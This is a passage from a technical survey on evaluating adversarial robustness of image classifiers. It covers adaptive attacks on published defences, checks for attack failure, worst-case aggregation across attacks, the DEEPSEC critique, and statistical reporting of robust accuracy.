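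By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 of these defences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and got around all of them with existing techniques. In all but one case the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked. The table gives results for five of the image defences on CIFAR-10, with ε unchanged.

| Defence | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
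|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Some defences kept part of their accuracy under the stronger attacks. One was mixup inference, which averages a network's answers over blends of the image with other images. The network it was added to kept 42.5% accuracy under attack on its own, and the stronger attack removed almost all the accuracy that mixup inference had seemed to add.

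The ensemble diversity defence needed no new idea at first. It trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its developers had tested it with ten PGD steps of ε/10. A pixel that starts at its original value can then reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
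| Original test, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Second attack, which starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

More than 40 of the 48 points disappeared through better settings for PGD alone.

Testing other defences required an attack with a different goal. *The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores shift suspiciously, and reports that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector works on PGD because PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, and on CW because CW stops so close to the decision boundary that noise undoes the change. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images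 when it used a single source of noise, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. However, automated attacks can sometimes match or beat tailored ones. Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for randomised models reduced accuracy to 26.3% on what appears to be the same adversarially trained ME-Net, while the tailored attack reduced it to 32%. Automation may also improve. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which language-model agents attacked defences by themselves. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but 13% of real implementations, and another succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively. These results may already be out of date.

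### Checking the attack before trusting the score

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing, and Carlini and colleagues provide a longer checklist for developers and reviewers. The main checks follow from simple logic:

- **More iterations should not weaken an attack.** An attack that keeps its best result can only improve with more steps. If accuracy rises, or if a single large step beats many small ones, the search is getting stuck.
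- **A larger ε should not raise accuracy.** True robust accuracy never rises with ε, so a rise in the measured figure means that the attack has missed errors.
- **An attack with no limit on ε should break every image.** It could simply replace the image with one from another class. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Its developers saw accuracy fall as ε grew and took that as evidence against masking.
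- **A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. When Square Attack beats APGD, as it does on k-WTA, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Random changes should not find errors that a gradient attack misses.** A directed search should be much better than guessing.

A failed check can have more than one cause. Random perturbations with many restarts cut one MNIST defence below 50% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues found that its outputs varied so much that it misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. A defence can also pass the checks without being robust. They had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the developers' attack was designed to raise the scores of several wrong classes at once, when it needed only one of them to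 score highest.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by modifying the network slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then running the attack on the modified network. If the attack can't find an adversarial example there, its failure on the unmodified network is not evidence of robustness. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that break the defences passed.

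In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) compute six indicators to find out why an attack failed, and suggest a repair for each.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is 0 or the program returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
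| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving noticeably at the end | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, they track the best loss so far and measure how much of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If an attack reduces its loss from 4.0 to 1.1 by step 90 and to 1.0 by step 100, the last ten steps contributed 0.1 of the total improvement of 3.0, or 3.3%. That is above the 1% limit, so the attack should run for longer.

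Pintor and colleagues save computation by first checking the gradients and the stability of predictions on a few images, since a full attack is pointless if either is bad. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and try an unlimited attack only if nothing else explains the attack's failure. The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but the last two still need somebody who understands the defence. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may succeed even if no indicator detects a problem.

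### Randomised and purifying defences

AutoAttack needs changes for a model that can give different answers to the same image. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and judged each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the model would often classify the image correctly on a new random draw. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

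The developers of Mixup inference tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations. But each run had followed unreliable gradients, and averaging poor perturbations usually produces another poor one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the random mixing in every step of the attack.

A test of a randomised model must also state what counts as an error. Suppose the model mislabels an altered image in 60% of runs, so its expected accuracy on that image is 40%. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once, but all ten attempts will succeed only 0.6% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used the strict rule, ten errors out of ten, as an extra check on stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Accuracy was still below 10%, so the defence's failure did not depend on a lenient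 definition of error.

Recent purifying defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These defences add noise to the input and then remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients through this process and too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the defences failed, including versions that take a majority vote over several draws. A separate group reached the same conclusion. PixelDefend had much the same problem seven years earlier. Talluri also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, so even adversarial training needs checking.

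Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report one of the highest recent robust accuracies for a randomised model, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their network's units behave like coupled oscillators that start from random states, and it is not trained on adversarial examples. They tested it with the randomised version of AutoAttack, using 20 draws, and with Square Attack, transfer attacks and PGD with up to 100 steps. They warn against comparing the result directly with RobustBench scores for deterministic models, which come from a different version of AutoAttack.

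This evaluation is more careful than those most of the defences above received at first, but there are reasons to wait for an independent adaptive attack. Robustness drops sharply when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, although clean accuracy improves. That could be a real property of the network, or the two-dimensional version could just be harder to attack. Twenty draws may also be too few, given that the attack on k-WTA needed 20,000 samples per step. Habibi and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% for DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, but Kassis and colleagues found that faulty tests had made defences of this type look more robust than they were.

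### How researchers choose what to re-test

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they tested. They fixed the list before seeing the results and reported every case, but they chose defences that illustrated distinct ideas, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. A sample chosen for variety can't provide a failure rate for all published defences. People may also be more likely to re-test a defence if its claims look suspicious, and to publish the re-test if the defence breaks.

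Athalye and colleagues' study is less open to this objection because they took every defence of a certain kind from one conference. Their result of seven successful attacks out of nine fairly describes that group, but the group is small and dates from 2018. Croce and Hein's sample is larger and includes many variants of adversarial training, which helps explain why its median fall is so much smaller. But they depended on developers to supply models or code, and several did not reply or could not supply them. If developers with weaker defences were less willing to share them, the true overestimates were larger than the sample suggests.

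## Reporting robust accuracy over several attacks

To test a model thoroughly, researchers run several attacks on it and then have to combine the results into one score. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, and researchers run four attacks with the same perturbation budget on each image.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
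| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |
| D | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 60% |

The average accuracy is 60%, and so is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. But only images 9 and 10 are classified correctly under all four attacks, so the per-image worst-case accuracy is 20%.

Average accuracy over the four attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random. Accuracy under the strongest single attack describes an attacker who knows which attack works best overall but has to use it on every image. The per-image worst case describes an attacker who tries all four on each image and submits whichever result works. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private, so a security claim must use the per-image worst case, which is also the only one of the three measures that fits the definition of robust accuracy.

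Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if image $i$ survives attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $K$ attacks and $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\min_a s_{a,i}\;\le\;\min_a\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{a,i}\;\le\;\frac{1}{KN}\sum_a\sum_i s_{a,i}.$$

All three scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the per-image worst case, on the left, is the tightest. The average is also flawed because adding a useless attack raises it. A fifth attack that causes no new errors would raise the average to 68% without changing the other two scores. For the k-WTA network in the previous section, the average accuracy over AutoAttack's four attacks is 43.0%, more than twice the per-image worst case over the same four.

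Researchers can't work out the per-image worst case from the four accuracy percentages alone. They need a list of the images that each attack broke. If four attacks each leave 60% accuracy on ten images, they could all break the same four images, for a worst-case accuracy of 60%, or break all ten between them, for a worst-case accuracy of 0%.

Averages still appear in current tools. Talluri's testing software computes a "Security Score" that weights clean accuracy at 40%, the attacks' average failure rate at 40% and certified robustness at 20%. With no certified images, the classifier above would score 0.64, and adding the useless fifth attack would raise this to 0.67. The 23.5-point gap mentioned earlier, from the same preprint, is the drop from accuracy in ℓ∞ alone to accuracy in each model's worst norm. The difference between average and worst-case robustness in that experiment is only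 11.2 points. The "worst case" here is a model's lowest accuracy in any single norm, so counting the worst result for each image across all norms could give a lower figure.

### The DEEPSEC audit

DEEPSEC is a software platform with its own versions of many published attacks and defences. Its developers, Ling and colleagues, used it for a large comparison they presented at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) advised readers to disregard the comparison's main results, except as evidence about transfer attacks.

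Ling and colleagues made adversarial images on an undefended network, replayed them on each defended network and averaged the accuracies. By Carlini's count, ℓ∞ attacks had 50% of the weight in this average, ℓ2 attacks had 45% and ℓ0 attacks had 5%. A defence with 80% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 60% against ℓ2 and 0% against ℓ0 would average 0.5 × 80 + 0.45 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 67%, although an ℓ0 attacker would always succeed. The weights depend on how many attacks of each type the developers happened to include, as they do in MultiRobustBench's average.

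Several of the results contradicted what researchers already knew:

- **Defences.** A simple form of adversarial training, called NAT, had the highest average on CIFAR-10, ahead of PGD training. Earlier attacks had found NAT less accurate than PGD training in every norm.
- **Attacks.** On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%.
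- **Budgets.** An MNIST attacker did worse with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2, which is a sign of a failing attack.

Averaging was only part of the problem. Ling and colleagues' version of PGD training also differed from the original. It mixed clean images into the training, used a smaller network and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. We can't tell from the published figures how much each fault contributed. Reporting the worst case for each image would not have fixed the comparison, because the replayed images were not designed to fool the defended networks.

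Carlini had already raised these objections on the project's GitHub page. In the discussion under *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), the DEEPSEC side replied that practical security is relative. They argued that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is perfectly secure, and that an average can capture such differences. They added that PGD training protects a network only within its perturbation budget. Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees but answered that worst-case accuracy already measures them. His example was the large gap between PGD training and PixelDefend in the re-tests, where one is clearly better even though neither is near 100%.

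The second dispute, under *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), concerned the replayed images. The DEEPSEC side pointed out that the paper's stated threat model is an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. It also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Both points about adaptive attacks are true, but they are reasons to report the lowest accuracy found as an upper bound, and they don't justify a weaker test. Carlini asked for the restriction to appear beside every general conclusion, including the claim that the defences are "more or less effective". He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

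### Which images count

An attack can seem weaker or stronger depending on which images the researchers count. DEEPSEC, for example, tested two attacks that aim at the class the network considers least likely. LLC takes a single step towards that class, and ILLC takes many, which makes ILLC much stronger. Yet LLC appeared to fool the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on 38.8% of images and ILLC on only 16.3%.

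Carlini explains the reversal in a longer draft of the critique. Ling and colleagues tested the defended network only on images that had already fooled the undefended one. ILLC had fooled the undefended network on all 1,000 images, but LLC on just 134. So LLC fooled the defended network on about 52 images and ILLC on about 163. If none of the other 866 LLC images would have fooled the defended network, LLC's success rate over all 1,000 is 5.2%. The true rate may be a little higher, since nobody tested those 866 images, but they had failed even against the undefended network.

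Leaving out images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack, which can inflate a mean critical ε, can also reverse a comparison of robust accuracies. Take two models tested on 1,000 images:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Correct under attack | 500 | 450 |
| Robust accuracy, all images | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Survival among images correct before the attack | 52.6% | 64.3% |

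Model D labels fewer images correctly both with and without an attack. It scores 12 points higher in the last row because that row leaves out images the model misclassifies without an attack, which removes Model D's 300 hardest images from the test.

The two denominators for attack success rates cause similar confusion. If the rate covers the whole test set, as Cinà and colleagues define it, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. If it covers only images that were correct at first, the conversion is

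$$\mathrm{RA}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate}).$$

For a model with 85% clean accuracy, a success rate of 40% means a robust accuracy of 60% under the first definition and 51% under the second, so a reader who mixes up the definitions will be off by 9 percentage points.

With targeted attacks, neither conversion from success rate to robust accuracy works. If an attack turns 30 of 100 correctly classified images into the chosen class and 25 into some other wrong class, its success rate is 30%, but robust accuracy is at most 45%. For minimum-norm attacks with no limit on distance, a success rate means little, and Carlini recommends reporting the distance the attacks needed.

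### Choosing ε after the test

A researcher who tests at several perturbation sizes and then publishes one result can pick the most flattering size. In this invented example, a new defence and an older one are about equally robust:

| ε (ℓ∞) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older defence | 80% | 68% | 55% | 43% | 32% |
| New defence | 78% | 67% | 57% | 46% | 31% |
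| Difference | −2 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

The result at 8/255 would show a 3-point improvement if published alone, but the average difference over all five sizes is 0.2 points. Fixing ε before the test prevents researchers from choosing a size for its result, and publishing the whole curve lets readers compare the results at every size. The customary budgets are arbitrary but useful here, because a researcher who uses one has clearly not chosen it to suit the result.

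Detectors, which try to flag adversarial images, also need their thresholds fixed in advance, because a real defender doesn't know which attack will come. DEEPSEC tuned the thresholds separately for each attack. The tuning was meant to give the detectors similar false-alarm rates, but according to Carlini's draft these still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates were not comparable.

### Sampling error

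A test set is a sample of the images that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If $p$ is the measured robust accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 points for 100 images, 3.1 points for 1,000 and 1.0 point for 10,000. Many improvements that papers report are smaller than 3 points, and attacks that need a lot of computation are often run on 1,000 images or fewer.

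The formula accounts only for the choice of images, not for variation between training seeds, which can be much larger, or for random choices in the attack. DEEPSEC reported no error bars. When Carlini ran its version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 new images for every run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have had another source. If two attacks both vary this much, their single-run results must differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

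A confidence interval doesn't account for the error from using a weak attack, and testing more images doesn't reduce that error. A result of 57.4% ± 1.0 on 10,000 images precisely measures how often the model classified images correctly under the attacks used, but its robust accuracy could still be 40%.

### Comparing two models image by image

Suppose Model E keeps 52% accuracy on 1,000 images and Model F keeps 49%. Each score has a margin of about 3.1 points. If the models had faced separate samples, the margin for the difference would be 4.4 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be chance. But researchers normally test both models on the same images, and can then sort the images by what happened to each:

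| | F correct under attack | F wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **E correct under attack** | 470 | 50 |
| **E wrong under attack** | 20 | 460 |

The 930 images on which the models agree add nothing to the difference, however hard or easy they are. Only the other 70 matter, and E wins on 50 of them. If the models were equally robust, each would win on about 35, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.) With $b$ images that only E gets right and $c$ that only F gets right, the difference and its 95% margin are

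$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

which gives 3.0 ± 1.6 points.

The gain in precision depends on how often the models agree. If E alone had been right on 250 images and F alone on 220, the scores would still be 52% and 49%, but the margin of error would be 4.2 points, hardly better than with separate samples. Models can't be assumed to agree, since Bosman and colleagues found that the fragile images of one MNIST network may be robust in another. Agreement should usually be high between variants of one model, and small differences matter most in those comparisons.

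Both models should face the same attacks with the same limits on computation, and an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Publishing the result for every image and attack would let other researchers make the comparison later. They could also run a new attack and lower the worst-case accuracy to account for any additional images it breaks, without repeating the old tests.

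### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds the accuracy of a model without adversarial training. It compares the accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with the best ordinary accuracy published by the year each model appeared, and also with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture. The table gives the adversarially trained models' average shortfall in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

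| Leaderboard | Models | Below the best of their year | Below the same architecture | Ten most robust, below the best of any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.4 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Even the ten most robust models on each leaderboard are 6 to 21 points behind the best ordinary model. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model of any year, rather than of its own year, makes little difference because the records date from 2020 for the CIFAR datasets and 2022 for ImageNet.

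The third number helps someone decide whether to use a robust model at all. The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and it presumably fails on nearly every attacked image. If a share $q$ of images comes from an attacker, the two models are equally accurate when

$$93.6(1-q)+75.28q=99.5(1-q),$$

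or when $q$ is about 7%. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. The same calculation for CIFAR-100, with 75.13% and 44.78% against 96.08%, gives about 32%. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and a user who fears attacks more than ordinary mistakes would switch sooner. Without the ordinary model's accuracy, nobody could make it at all.

Adversarial training explains only part of these gaps, because the best ordinary models often also have newer architectures and more training data. The ImageNet record, for example, belongs to CoCa, a large model trained on images with captions. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 models, and the table's fourth column uses only those. For 94 others he substituted a related architecture, and at least one substitution seems wrong. He puts the most robust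 CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That is the same figure he uses for this substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The shortfall would be 5.6 points if he had instead used the 80.75% he lists for another wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

Even exact matches can differ in training data and methods, since about a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard used extra data. Researchers who train a robust model could avoid most of these problems by also training the same network without attacks and publishing its accuracy.

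### A reporting table

The entries below describe an imaginary CIFAR-10 model. To report a real test, replace them with its results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test images | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 in ℓ∞, fixed before the test |
| Clean accuracy | 9,100 of 10,000 (91.0%) |
| Same network with ordinary training | 95.8% |
| Attacks and maximum effort per image | APGD, 2,000 passes; Square Attack, 5,000 queries; adaptive attack, 20,000 passes |
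| Accuracy under each attack alone | 61.2%; 66.0%; 58.9% |
| Robust accuracy (images that survive every attack) | At most 5,740 of 10,000 (57.4%, sampling error ±1.0) |
| Success rate among images correct before the attack | 3,360 of 9,100 (36.9%) |
| Robust accuracy at other sizes | 2/255: 82.3%; 4/255: 74.6%; 16/255: 21.5% |
| Comparison with an earlier model on the same images and attacks | Only the new model correct: 610; only the earlier model correct: 420; difference +1.9 points (±0.6) |
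| Randomness | Model gives the same answer every time; one training seed |
| Results for each image and attack | Public file, with the altered images |
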